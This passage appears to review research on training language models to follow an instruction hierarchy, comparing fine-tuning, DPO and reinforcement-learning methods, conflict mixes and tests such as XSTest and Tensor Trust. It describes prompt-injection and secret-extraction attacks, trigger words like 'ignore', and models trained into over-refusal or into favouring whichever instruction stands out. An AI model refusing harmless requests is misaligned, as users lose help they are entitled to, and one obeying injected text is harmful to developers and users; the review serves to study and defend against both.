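Yang and colleagues compare supervised fine-tuning and DPO more directly, using the roughly 43,000 examples they built with their solver. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on the fine-tuned model. Their comparison is therefore between supervised training alone and supervised training followed by DPO.

The evaluation has three conditions. In the reference condition, the model receives only the instruction it should follow. In the aligned condition, other text in the prompt agrees with that instruction, and in the conflict condition, a lower-ranked instruction contradicts it. The table gives scores out of 100 for following rules in a single exchange, such as avoiding commas when the user has asked for at least three. The user's requests in this test are ordinary messages, not saved settings.

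| Model and training | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original | 88.4 | 84.3 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 82.5 | 78.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised then DPO | 88.3 | 87.6 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 79.6 | 71.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 27.0 | 23.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised then DPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 41.9 |

Supervised training gave Qwen its best conflict score but made it somewhat worse at following rules when nothing conflicted. Llama lost much more of this ability and could then follow only about a quarter of the rules it received on their own. Adding DPO restored nearly all of the lost ability in both models and kept a clear gain on conflicts. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, showed the same pattern. Its reference score, measured without conflicts, fell from 83.1 to 47.2 after supervised training and rose to 84.5 after DPO.

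The recovery is surprising because DPO started from the damaged model and its loss measures change relative to that model. Yang and colleagues don't explain the recovery. They also didn't run DPO on the original models, so it is unclear whether the supervised stage helped at all.

Some of the approved answers may also be flawed. In a sample training entry from the paper, the system message requires JSON and the user asks for a poem about the sea. The approved answer is a JSON error message saying that the assistant cannot compose the poem. But a poem can go inside JSON, so one answer could have satisfied both instructions. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to copy this needless refusal word for word. The full set probably contains other false conflicts, because in a trial on 200 pairs of instructions, about 9% of the contradictions that GPT-5-mini reported were wrong.

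DPO didn't help everywhere. In one task, the system message contains an instruction to identify the language of a text, and the user's message may contain a different instruction, such as to summarize it. DPO raised Qwen's conflict score from 4.5 to 70.7. Llama's rose only from 0.6 to 15.2, and its score in the aligned condition fell from 95.4 to 47.9. A builder would want to catch such a drop in the aligned score before release, because aligned prompts resemble the everyday case in which a user's settings fit the rules.

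Conversations with two user turns are closer to stored settings, because a product may insert the user's custom instructions into every prompt, so a contradiction doesn't go away after one answer. Yang and colleagues found that most of the models they compared did worse when the user repeated the conflicting instruction in the second turn than when it appeared only in the first. DPO raised the average conflict score on these tests from 26.6 to 36.6 for Qwen and from 20.3 to 38.7 for Llama, but both models still failed more often than not.

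They also designed their own loss, which compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. It had little effect on rule following in single-exchange conflicts, raising Qwen's score from 33.5 to 35.5 and Llama's from 13.8 to 14.7, perhaps partly because they used a learning rate one-fifth as high as for DPO. The effect on tool use was much larger. In a test involving the messaging service Slack, the conflict score rose from 1.0 to 74.5 for Qwen and from 0 to 32.5 for Llama. DPO did about as well for Qwen, at 76.0, but left Llama at 0.

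### Rewards from a program

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a finished English or French recipe. Suppose the recipe assistant writes the four answers below, and a program like those that Guo and colleagues use as graders checks only whether the text is in English:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A low-sugar recipe in pirate English | 1 |
| A sugary recipe in plain English | 1 |
| A low-sugar recipe in French | 0 |
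| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 1 |

Training would discourage the French recipe, a mistake the model made itself. In DPO, by contrast, another model usually writes the rejected answer, which may be one the model in training would never have produced. But the program gives the refusal the same score as the best recipe. More checks could distinguish the two, for instance by looking for a list of ingredients that includes sugar or honey.

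If all four answers were in English, their scores would be equal and the model would learn little from the prompt. An attacker model like the one in IH-Challenge helps by looking for messages on which the current model still fails.

A program is harder to exploit than a language-model judge because persuasive wording doesn't affect it, but it can still be wrong. A language detector might not recognise "Arr, simmer yer chickpeas" as English, and training would suppress the pirate voice that the developer allows. To reduce such errors, Guo and colleagues ignored harmless differences in format, such as whether JSON appears inside a code block. They also mixed in ordinary tasks such as writing and tool use so the model would keep its other abilities.

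### Compliance as a constraint

A single score has to combine obedience to the developer with usefulness to the user. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, keep the two apart. Their method uses reinforcement learning to make answers as useful to the user as possible, provided that average compliance with the system prompt stays above a threshold:

maximise the average of r_user, subject to the average of r_sys ≥ 0.7

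A further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, assigns both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It judges each answer once against the system prompt alone and once against the user's request alone.

For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. A program converts each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then combines the two advantages:

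A = A_user + λA_sys

The weight λ changes during training:

λ_new = max(0, λ − η(average r_sys − 0.7))

Here η is the step size. When average compliance is below 0.7, λ rises and compliance counts for more. When average compliance is above 0.7, λ falls and can reach 0.

The recipe pair shows a weakness in this design. Suppose the group contains only those two recipes. The system judge ranks the English one higher, so its A_sys is +1 and the French recipe's is −1. The user judge is given only the request for French, so it ranks the French one higher. The English recipe then has a combined advantage of λ − 1, and the French one has 1 − λ. Training favours English only while λ is above 1. Once compliance is high enough for λ to fall below 1, the same example trains the model to break the developer's rule.

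This happens because the constraint applies to average compliance, so a model could meet it by complying fully on 70% of prompts and not at all on the rest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method controls compliance only in expectation, but they also call it a strict boundary, which overstates what it enforces.

They trained on 1,800 prompts from Mu and colleagues' data, half conflicting and half compatible, and tested on another 200. The user's side is again a live message. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, with system compliance first and usefulness to the user second:

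| Training | Conflicting prompts | Compatible prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.67 / 0.39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.63 / 0.38 | 0.64 / 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.39 |
| Reward for compliance only | 0.85 / 0.21 | 0.86 / 0.27 |
| Reward for usefulness only | 0.50 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.79 |
| HIPO | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.73 / 0.68 |

Rewarding compliance alone produced the most obedient model, but it was of little use, even on prompts without a conflict. Grading only the developer's rule risks the same result. HIPO did much better on prompts without a conflict, improving both compliance and usefulness. Its result on conflicting prompts is harder to interpret, because a high usefulness score there could mean either that the model followed the part of the request that the rules allowed or that it gave the user what the developer had forbidden.

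The ranking of methods also depends on the judge. For a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, DeepSeek scored HIPO above supervised fine-tuning on both compliance (0.711 against 0.624) and usefulness (0.526 against 0.466). When Chen and colleagues had other models score the same answers, Claude rated supervised fine-tuning higher on compliance (0.527 against 0.489), and GPT-4o rated it higher on usefulness (0.427 against 0.389). HIPO trained on DeepSeek's scores, so some of its advantage may come from fitting how that judge scores.

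For user settings, a builder could fix the problem at its source by hiding overruled settings from the user judge. Yang and colleagues' procedure for finding contradictions could delete "Answer in French" and leave the pirate voice and the low-sugar preference. The French and English recipes would then earn the same usefulness score, and no value of λ would favour the French one. The threshold would still need to be well above 0.7, because with λ at 0 the reward would not favour the English one either.

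## How the mix of fitting and contradicting examples changes behaviour

The recipe assistant's builder also has to decide how many training examples should contain a conflict. In controlled comparisons, adding conflicts made models better at following the higher-priority instruction, and adding examples that only look like conflicts made them less likely to refuse harmless requests. Nobody has established the best ratio, though, and most of the evidence concerns ordinary user messages rather than saved settings.

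### Training with and without lookalikes

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on different parts of IH-Challenge. The full dataset has four kinds of task:

- Single-rule tasks, such as always including the word "kiwi".
- Multi-rule tasks, which combine two to six of those rules.
- Form-filling tasks, in which the model reads a message and replies in a strict format such as "city=Rome".
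- Lookalikes, which the model fails if it refuses.

In one run the researchers left out the lookalikes, and in another they left out both the lookalikes and the single-rule tasks. Higher is better in every column:

| Training tasks | Robustness in conflicts | Over-refusal score | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| No lookalikes | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
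| No lookalikes or single-rule tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

The over-refusal score comes from harmless prompts that resemble conflicts. The safety and helpfulness scores come from sensitive conversations whose system message contains a safety policy.

Leaving out the lookalikes raised robustness by 1.6 points and safety by 1.7, but lowered the over-refusal score by 11.9 points and helpfulness by 16.0. Before this training, GPT-5-Mini scored 0.841 on robustness and about 0.85 on over-refusal. So training on the conflicting tasks alone produced all of the gain in robustness but left the over-refusal score slightly lower than at the start. Training on both the conflicting tasks and the lookalikes improved both scores.

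Part of that improvement is limited to requests that resemble the training lookalikes. The over-refusal score averages two tests. The full dataset raised the score from 0.79 to 1.00 on the test that resembles the lookalikes, but the score went from 0.91 to 0.90 on the other, which is adapted from the prompt-injection game Tensor Trust. The fall in helpfulness is better evidence that lookalikes affect how the model handles other kinds of requests, because the sensitive conversations weren't modelled on passwords and PINs.

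The third run also had no lookalikes, yet its over-refusal score was much better than the second run's. One possible reason is that refusing often earns full marks on single-rule tasks but is much less likely to satisfy several rules at once. "Sorry, I can't help with that" contains no emoji, swear word, competitor's name or secret PIN, so it satisfies all the rules that forbid those things. It fails when the required answer is "city=Rome". If a refusal satisfied half of the single rules, and the multi-rule tasks drew their rules independently and used each number from two to six equally often, it would satisfy only about 10% of those tasks. If this explanation is right, a builder can limit over-refusal by adding lookalikes or by choosing conflicts that a refusal doesn't solve.

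Over-refusal has been a known side effect since the first work on this kind of training. Wallace and colleagues reported in 2024 that their trained models sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests, and they expected more data to solve the problem. IH-Challenge partly supports that expectation, since data aimed at over-refusal did reduce it.

But even the model trained on the full dataset got worse at ordinary conversation. On questions typical of ChatGPT use, its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score meant to reflect users' style preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Lookalikes train a model to answer, but they don't teach it to answer in a way the user likes. The drop would deserve attention in a product with personas, where style matters a lot.

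### What the trade would cost a product

Suppose 1,000 people with customized settings each have one conversation with the recipe assistant, and 50 of those conversations contain a conflict. Applying the rates from Guo and colleagues, and treating every failure on the over-refusal tests as a refusal, gives:

| Training tasks | Rule violations in 50 conflicts | Wrongful refusals in 950 other conversations |
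|---|---|---|
| None of these (original model) | 8.0 | 142.5 |
| All four kinds | 3.0 | 47.5 |
| No lookalikes | 2.2 | 160.6 |
| No lookalikes or single-rule tasks | 3.8 | 96.0 |

Removing the lookalikes from the full dataset prevents about 0.8 violations and adds about 113 wrongful refusals.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on how harmful each error is. Let c be the share of conversations with a conflict, and suppose one violation is as bad as k wrongful refusals. Removing the lookalikes is worthwhile only if:

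0.016 × c × k > 0.119 × (1 − c)

If 5% of conversations contain a conflict (c = 5%), k has to be more than about 141. An answer in French is clearly not 141 times as bad as refusing to suggest dinner. A wrong insulin dose might be, so a builder may want a separate safeguard for such rules instead of a model that refuses more of everything. If half of conversations contained a conflict, k would only have to be more than about 7.4.

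These rates come from deliberately hard tests and overstate the errors in ordinary use. Most of the 950 compatible conversations would look nothing like a conflict. If only 95 of them did, removing the lookalikes would add about 11 refusals instead of 113. The added refusals would equal the violations prevented if about seven of the 950 resembled the test prompts. The conflicts would usually be easier too, because someone who saves a preference for French isn't attacking the assistant, so removing the lookalikes would probably prevent fewer than 0.8 violations. The tests also used live messages, and nobody has measured this trade-off for stored settings.

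### Half conflicts against none

All of the IH-Challenge runs included conflicts. Zheng and colleagues tested what conflicts add by training models on two sets of 7,192 examples. One set had only compatible examples, while in the other Claude had rewritten half of the requests to create conflicts. They trained on both sets using reinforcement learning with the same kind of grading program.

The table shows the percentage of conflicts that each model handled correctly on IHEval, a separate benchmark for instruction hierarchies. In all three conditions, the model reasoned before answering and had a prompt telling it that the system message takes precedence.

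| Model | Before training | Compatible only | Half conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 34.3 | 42.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 47.8 | 53.0 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.0 | 22.1 | 38.3 |

Compatible examples alone raised the scores by 2 to 8 points. A model that gets better at following the system message will also follow it in some conflicts, even without training on any. Replacing half of the examples with conflicts added another 9 to 16 points. The two sets were the same size, so this is the clearest evidence that models learn something from conflicts that they don't learn from compatible examples.

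Training on conflicts did little harm on other tests. On IHEval's compatible prompts, the models trained on the half-and-half set did as well as the others or slightly better, and Phi did 7 points better. On harmless prompts from a test of attempts to bypass safety rules, the half-and-half set left Qwen3 4B's response rate unchanged and lowered the other models' rates by 1.6 to 3.6 points, most for Phi. The published rates are consistent with a test of 250 prompts, so those falls amount to four to nine prompts per model.

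The true share of conflicts was probably nearer 44%, because some of the rewritten examples contained no contradiction.

The same set produced a very different model when the researchers switched off reasoning during training and testing. Qwen3 14B then answered only 12.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 96.4% when it reasoned. The problem was hard to see in its IHEval scores, which were 88.4% on compatible prompts and 62.1% on conflicts. Smaller models were less affected, with Qwen3 8B answering 77.6% of the harmless prompts and Qwen3 4B 92.4%. A mix that is safe for one way of training may therefore not be safe for another.

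This result also limits the explanation suggested for IH-Challenge. Qwen3 14B learned to refuse even though a refusal would fail the program's check in many of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, such as those that require eight highlighted sections. Choosing conflicts that a refusal doesn't solve therefore isn't always enough to keep a model from learning to refuse.

### Few conflicts, all of them easy

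Bolliger and Jäger provide the only result here that directly involves user settings. Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 examples in their supervised stage contained a conflict, and all of those were easy. They came in four types of 250 examples each:

- A user asks for credentials that a platform rule protects.
- A user tries to replace the developer's persona.
- An article contains an instruction that contradicts the developer's task.
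- An article contains an instruction that contradicts the user's request.

None of them involved a conflict between a developer rule and a user setting. When the researchers tested such conflicts as plain text, without the special markers, priority adherence fell from 0.633 before the supervised stage to 0.300 after it.

That is a fall from 19 to 9 correct answers out of 30. A paired test gives a p-value between about 0.002 and 0.09, depending on how much the two sets of correct answers overlap. The overall decline across all ten types of conflict, from 198 to 148 correct answers out of 300, is more certain.

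It would be easy to blame the missing type of conflict, but the other results don't support that:

| Higher instruction against lower | Easy examples in training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rule against user setting | No | 0.633 | 0.300 |
| Platform rule against user setting | No | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| User setting against live request | No | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| User setting against retrieved text | No | 0.767 | 0.367 |
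| Developer rule against live request | Yes | 0.700 | 0.433 |
| Live request against retrieved text | Yes | 0.633 | 0.367 |
| Average of all ten types | | 0.660 | 0.493 |

The four types with easy training examples fell by 0.18 on average, and the six without them fell by 0.16, so training on easy conflicts of one type gave no visible protection on harder ones.

The model does not seem to have learned to obey every user setting. It could have learned this from the supervised data, where Bolliger and Jäger chose settings that always fitted the answer, even in the 1,000 conflicts. But then it should have favoured settings over live requests and retrieved text more often than before, and it did so less often.

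A better explanation is that the model became more willing to follow whichever instruction stood out. In the plain-text conflicts, it followed the lower-priority instruction in 45.3% of cases, up from 33.7%. That instruction comes later in the text, which may make it stand out. Refusals rose only from 3.7% to 8.0%, and empty answers from none to 1%, so neither explains most of the decline.

A larger test on SEP, a public benchmark, gave a similar result. Each prompt contains a stray question in text that the model should only process, such as a question about the largest bone in the body at the end of an email. After the supervised stage, the model answered the stray question in 93.6% of 1,500 prompts. The rate was 67.5% for the original Llama with its normal chat format and 13.1% after standard DPO. Bolliger and Jäger likewise conclude that the supervised stage taught the model to follow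 whatever instruction was most noticeable.

The format and style of the data may also have contributed. The supervised examples all used level markers, but the plain-text test had none. Many of the answers came from Alpaca, whose short, formulaic style could have replaced some of the model's earlier behaviour. Bolliger and Jäger didn't repeat the stage with no conflicts or with several thousand, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from having only 10% conflicts.

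The easy conflicts did seem to help with tasks very close to them. The model's resistance to Tensor Trust attacks meant to extract a secret rose from 16.8% to 56.1%, while its resistance to attacks meant to make it say a forbidden phrase rose only from 18.6% to 22.2%. The examples in which the model refuses to disclose credentials are a plausible cause of the difference.

### Conflicts and nothing else

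*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* found that training only on conflicts did not produce a model that refuses everything, despite what the earlier results suggest. Its 9,544 preference pairs set one text-processing task against another and include no compatible examples. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B on them with DPO and tested both on four benchmarks with other kinds of conflict.

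They measured conflict resistance, which is the model's score when there is a conflict divided by its score on the same higher-priority task without one:

conflict resistance = score with a conflict / score without a conflict

Resistance, the score with a conflict divided by the score without one, rose by an average of 34.3 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. This ratio can also rise because the score without a conflict falls. For example, if a model scores 60 with a conflict and its score without one drops from 80 to 60, its resistance rises from 75% to 100% although it handles conflicts no better. The researchers therefore also tracked performance without conflicts, on the same four benchmarks and four tests of general ability. The average rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma, so a collapse in ordinary performance can't account for the gains.

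In a small fraction of cases, conflict resistance went above 100%, meaning the model did better when another message interfered. The researchers call this over-defence and recommend adding compatible examples because of it.

Several things probably kept the damage small. The correct answer in every pair carries out a task, so none of the examples rewards a refusal. Nearly every task appears in both the system message and the user message, so the model can't learn to ignore a particular kind of wording. Training was also short, with one pass through the data and about 150 updates, and DPO discourages large changes from the starting model.

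The general-ability tests may also have missed some of the damage, because they consist of things like arithmetic and biology questions, which don't resemble attacks. Guo and colleagues found the harm from leaving out lookalikes by testing harmless prompts that sounded forbidden. A fair comparison would run the same over-refusal tests on the goal-goal models.

Besides the risk of refusals, these pairs could teach a model to ignore compatible user settings. Measuring conflict resistance and average general ability wouldn't detect this.

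The researchers also trained each model on 6,306 conflicts from HieraSuite, the NVIDIA training set created by Jiang and colleagues, with and without their own goal-goal pairs. In 4,804 of the HieraSuite examples, a constraint in one message conflicts with the task in the other, and in the remaining 1,502, two constraints conflict. Adding the goal-goal pairs raised average conflict resistance by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma, while performance without conflicts fell by 0.2 and 0.9 points, respectively.

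The combined set had an advantage in that comparison because it had 15,850 pairs and received 248 updates instead of 99, so some of the gain could have come simply from more training. Replacing part of the HieraSuite subset with goal-goal pairs while keeping the total at 6,306 pairs would have separated the effect of variety from that of size.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* also describes HieraSuite as requiring a careful balance between different kinds of conflict, and presents its own pairs as a way to preserve general ability without that balancing. Its experiments don't test this directly, because they left out HieraSuite's compatible examples and didn't vary the proportions of either set.

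### Comparing the mixes

The table compares the datasets, with the share of conflicts in brackets. The counts for Bolliger and Jäger's preference stage are as planned, and about 8,700 of the 10,000 planned pairs ended up in the training set.

| Training set | Compatible examples | Conflicting examples | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, compatible only | 7,192 | None (0%) | Conflict scores rose by 2 to 8 points |
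| Bolliger and Jäger, supervised stage | 9,000 | 1,000 easy ones (10%) | Plain-text adherence fell from 0.66 to 0.49 |
| Zheng and colleagues, mixed | 3,596 | 3,596 (50%, about 44% after errors) | Conflict scores rose by 17 to 23 points |
| Yang and colleagues | 12,786 | 30,594 (71%) | Effects depended heavily on the training method |
| Bolliger and Jäger, preference stage | 2,000 lookalikes | 8,000 (80%) | Plain-text adherence rose from 0.49 to between 0.79 and 0.84 |
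| *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* | None | 9,544 (100%) | Conflict resistance rose by 34 and 19 points |
| Guo and colleagues, all tasks | Lookalikes and ordinary tasks | Three kinds of conflict task | Robustness and over-refusal both improved |
| Guo and colleagues, no lookalikes | Ordinary tasks | Three kinds of conflict task | Robustness improved, but not over-refusal |

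The rows in the table differ in too many ways besides the share of conflicts to show that more conflicts are always better. The 10% set used supervised fine-tuning and the 100% set used DPO. The goal-goal pairs helped Qwen much more than Gemma, which was already better at handling conflicts. The results also come from different tests, and gains in conflict resistance and adherence aren't on the same scale.

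The same data can give different results depending on the training loss. With Bolliger and Jäger's preference pairs, changing only the margin in the loss made a fivefold difference to over-refusal, so two teams using different losses could have drawn opposite conclusions about whether 2,000 lookalikes were enough.

### Share, variety and difficulty

A builder who wants to reuse one of these mixes needs to know which feature caused the result. The number, variety and difficulty of the conflicts can all affect it, but most of the studies changed at least two of these together.

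The share of conflicting examples is the easiest measure of the mix to count, but it can be misleading if some examples carry more weight in training than others. Yang and colleagues mark conflicting examples as more important than compatible ones in their training data. If each conflicting example counted twice as much as a compatible one, the conflicting examples would make up 71% of their set but 83% of the total weight.

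Reinforcement learning can shift the balance between compatible and conflicting prompts without explicit weights. Zheng and colleagues use a method that samples four answers to each prompt and trains the model on the differences between their scores. If all four pass or all four fail, the model learns almost nothing from that prompt. Suppose a model passes 90% of the time on compatible prompts and 40% of the time on conflicts. If the answers are independent, their scores will differ on about 34% of the compatible prompts and 84% of the conflicts. A set with equal numbers of each would get about 71% of its useful prompts from the conflicts. That share changes as the model improves on conflicts, even though the dataset stays the same.

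The mix in the validation data matters too. Bolliger and Jäger planned for lookalikes to make up a fifth of their preference pairs, but in a representative sample of 1,000 validation pairs, 703 were lookalikes. After each stage of training, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Lookalikes therefore largely determined the choice of checkpoint, and may have influenced the final models more than their share of the training set suggests.

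Examples are varied if they cover the different ways a model can go wrong. Bolliger and Jäger made all their lookalikes with six trigger words, such as "ignore" and "override". XSTest, a public benchmark, uses other alarming words in harmless questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" The model answered 92.0% of these after the supervised stage, but only 41% to 56% after preference training, depending on the loss. More lookalikes with the same six words probably wouldn't have helped much. This suggests training the recipe assistant on lookalikes based on diseases, foreign words, alcohol and knives, rather than on thousands of variations on "ignore".

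The variety of conflicts may also affect refusals. Bolliger and Jäger's version with merged levels had the same lookalikes but no conflicts among platform rules, developer rules and user settings. In many of those conflicts, particularly the ones with platform rules, the preferred answer was a refusal. The merged model answered 83.1% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 53.5% for the five-level model with the same margin. But on the researchers' own over-refusal test, the merged model refused 7.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for the five-level model. The two versions differed in other ways too, so the dropped conflicts may not be the cause, but the opposite results show that one over-refusal test is not enough to judge a mix.

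Difficulty can come from the conflict or from the task itself. Guo and colleagues kept their tasks easy and had an attacker make the conflicts hard. Training only on the harder kinds of task gave a robustness of 0.924, slightly below the 0.941 with the easier ones included. Hard examples therefore don't simply replace easy ones, although the run without easier tasks also lacked the lookalikes.

Much of the difficulty in the goal-goal pairs comes from the tasks themselves. Before training, Qwen3.5 9B gave exactly the right output for only 19.8% of the pairs. In 80.8% of the cases where its answer matched neither task's correct output, it had chosen the right task but done it wrong. Training on these pairs therefore teaches text processing as well as which instruction takes priority. The rewritten examples from Zheng and colleagues have a milder version of this problem. Claude passed the original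 checks on 66.4% of the compatible examples and 58.1% of the rewritten ones, so the half-and-half set probably had harder examples as well as more conflicts.

An experiment could separate the three effects for user settings. Each training set would contain 10,000 examples like those for the recipe assistant, with rules and settings conflicting in 10%, 30% or 50% of them. The builder would generate the conflicts from either 20 templates or 1,000, and choose either ones that the starting model usually gets right or ones that it usually gets wrong. Combining these options gives 12 training sets. Three training runs on each would also show how much the results vary by chance.

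Zheng and colleagues' runs took 12 to 18 hours on four H100 processors, so at that rate the 36 runs would need roughly 1,700 to 2,600 processor-hours. The tests should count three errors separately: following a setting that breaks a rule, refusing a request because a harmless setting looks suspicious, and answering a request but ignoring a setting the rules allow. None of the over-refusal scores above isolates the third error, which a model trained mostly on conflicts seems especially likely to make.

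## What carries over to settings the training never showed

Counting errors by type doesn't explain why a model avoids them. It may have learned that developers outrank users, or it may only have learned to recognise prompts that look like its training data. The recipe assistant's users will write settings that its builder didn't anticipate, so the model needs to have learned the order of authority.

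### Three versions of one test

Bolliger and Jäger built a test set of about 1,750 prompts that can help distinguish between these explanations. It has 458 conflicts, 994 harmless prompts in which compatible text replaces the conflicting text, and 300 conflicts rewritten as plain text without level markers. The test set reuses none of the source material for their training prompts.

Suppose the recipe assistant has remembered from earlier conversations that the user likes recipes in French. She now asks, "What can I cook with chickpeas tonight?" The three versions would be:

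| Version | Developer's language rule | Remembered preference | Form of the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | English only | Recipes in French | Separate, marked levels | A recipe in English |
| Conflict removed | English or French | Recipes in French | Separate, marked levels | A recipe in French |
| Plain text | English only | Recipes in French | One block that names each source in words | A recipe in English |

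Bolliger and Jäger remove a conflict by changing the lower-level text, while the second version here changes the developer's rule. The memory is then identical in all three versions, so a model can't tell from its wording whether to follow it. This version also shows when a model ignores memories, which their over-refusal test would miss because it counts only refusals.

A model that has stopped using memories answers correctly when a memory conflicts with the rule but fails when there is no conflict. A model that depends on the markers may pass both of those versions but follow the memory in the plain-text one. Averages can hide such failures. A model that answers everything in English, for example, passes two of the three versions, so it is better to count a scenario as passed only if all three answers are right. The builder should also repeat the test with the languages swapped, because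 a model may answer an English question in English without having read the rule.

In Bolliger and Jäger's plain-text results, preference training clearly helped across all ten types of conflict taken together. But when a developer rule conflicted with a stored user setting, even the best version solved only four more cases out of 30 than the original model, which could be chance. The model learned something that doesn't depend on the markers, but it is unclear whether it learned that stored settings rank below developer rules.

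### New conflicts for a trained model

The best evidence that hierarchy training carries over to unfamiliar conflicts comes from Guo and colleagues. After training GPT-5-Mini on IH-Challenge, they tested it on conflicts unlike the training tasks. Many of these tests needed a language model as judge. The scores below show how often the model followed the higher-priority instruction.

| Test | Before | After |
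|---|---|---|
| Developer–user conflicts | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System–user conflicts | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| System–developer conflicts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten cases | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| RealGuardrails, distracting examples | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The first three rows use multi-turn conversations in which people had tried to make earlier OpenAI models fail. Violations of developer rules fell from 17% to 5%, although training used tasks such as including the word "kiwi". Mu and colleagues built the RealGuardrails benchmark from assistants people had published, so its developer rules are closer to those of a real product. Violations in its handwritten cases fell from 18% to 11%. In both tests, the user's side of the conflict is a live message, so applying the results to stored settings is an inference.

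The score didn't change for system–developer conflicts, the only row in which the lower instruction comes from a developer. Guo and colleagues don't explain the result, but they describe the lower-priority text in conflicts as often coming from users or tools, so the model may have had little practice in overruling developers. If that is the reason, the model learned to resist particular roles more than it learned a rule for any two levels. The training might then help a product that stores the French preference in a user message, but not one that stores it in a developer message.

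Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B only on conflicts between system and user messages, then tested it on conflicts involving tools, a role absent from the training data. Its score on the tool conflicts rose from 33.3% to 38.7%, a gain of about 5 points, compared with 17 points in their main comparison on the same benchmark. Some of the learning carried over, but the model still failed most of the tool conflicts.

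### The cost to ordinary conversation

The same training made GPT-5-Mini somewhat worse at ordinary conversation, lowering its user preference score and its win rate against o1. Its scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the decline.

These falls may matter for customization because the grading programs gave no credit for warmth or a consistent voice, which people often customize. The ordinary writing tasks in the mix may not have been enough to protect those qualities. A model that has drifted towards plain, cautious answers might also be worse at playing a persona, such as a pirate.

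But neither score measures whether the model follows a particular user's settings. The preference score is meant to reflect what users like in general, so a recipe in pirate English could score badly even if one user asked for it. The win rate comes from a private set of questions chosen to represent economically valuable ChatGPT use. A model could score lower on both and still follow an instruction like "keep it short" more reliably than before.

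A builder could measure customization directly by asking the model the same questions with and without a saved style, both before and after training. A judge would then score how closely each answer matched the style. If adding the style changed the answers less after training than before, the training would have weakened customization.

### Harmless requests from another source

The choice of test also affects how safe a model looks for ordinary users. Bolliger and Jäger measured over-refusal with their own harmless prompts and with XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts sound unsafe. The table gives the share of prompts in each category.

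| Model | Own test: refused | XSTest: answered | XSTest: partly refused | XSTest: fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.044 | 0.806 | 0.024 | 0.170 |
| Standard DPO | 0.120 | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.540 |
| Linear margin | 0.024 | 0.535 | 0.061 | 0.404 |
| Bilateral margin | 0.057 | 0.556 | 0.184 | 0.260 |

The linear model appears to over-refuse less than the untrained model on the paper's own test, but it refused more than twice as many prompts as the untrained model on XSTest. The two tests gave quite different over-refusal rankings for the seven models compared (a rank correlation of 0.32, or −0.09 without the model that lacked the per-token level signal).

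The bilateral model answered only slightly more XSTest prompts than the linear one, but it fully refused far fewer. It often gave evasive replies instead, such as ones that began by clarifying that it was an AI. Someone who wants a recipe may find that almost as annoying as a refusal.

Bolliger and Jäger think the models learned a coarse rule to refuse when a prompt has level markers and also sounds hostile. The researchers' own harmless prompts have the same structure as the conflicts but mostly lack the hostile wording. XSTest contains that wording in questions like "How can I access Marge Simpson's internet browsing history?" Among the 25 prompts about the privacy of fictional characters, the untrained model answered 64%, the bilateral model 8% and the standard DPO model 4%.

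The wording of the XSTest prompts fits this explanation, but their layout also differs from the training data. Each prompt contains only a live request, whereas even the incomplete layouts in training always included a developer prompt. The unfamiliar layout can't be the whole cause, because the model answered most of the same prompts after the supervised stage. It could still have made the refusals learned in preference training more likely. Rerunning XSTest with a harmless developer prompt would help separate the effects of wording and layout.

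Tests that contain only attacks can favour the wrong model. On Tensor Trust, standard DPO resisted 90.6% of attacks, averaged over the two kinds of attack, while the bilateral version resisted 81.8%. A builder who looked only at those figures would choose standard DPO, even though it fully refused more than half of the safe XSTest prompts.

For the recipe assistant, a useful XSTest-style question would be "How do I kill a lobster quickly?" The builder could also put the alarming words in the profile, such as "I'm a hunter and I butcher my own deer", and then ask an ordinary question about stew.

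### Saved notes against an operator's policy

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) includes conflicts between an operator's rules and saved memory. Its 1,080 scenarios give an AI agent instructions from up to five sources: an operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool's output and a note saved in an earlier session. Each instruction might require a different style of capitalisation, for example, and a program checks which one the model followed.

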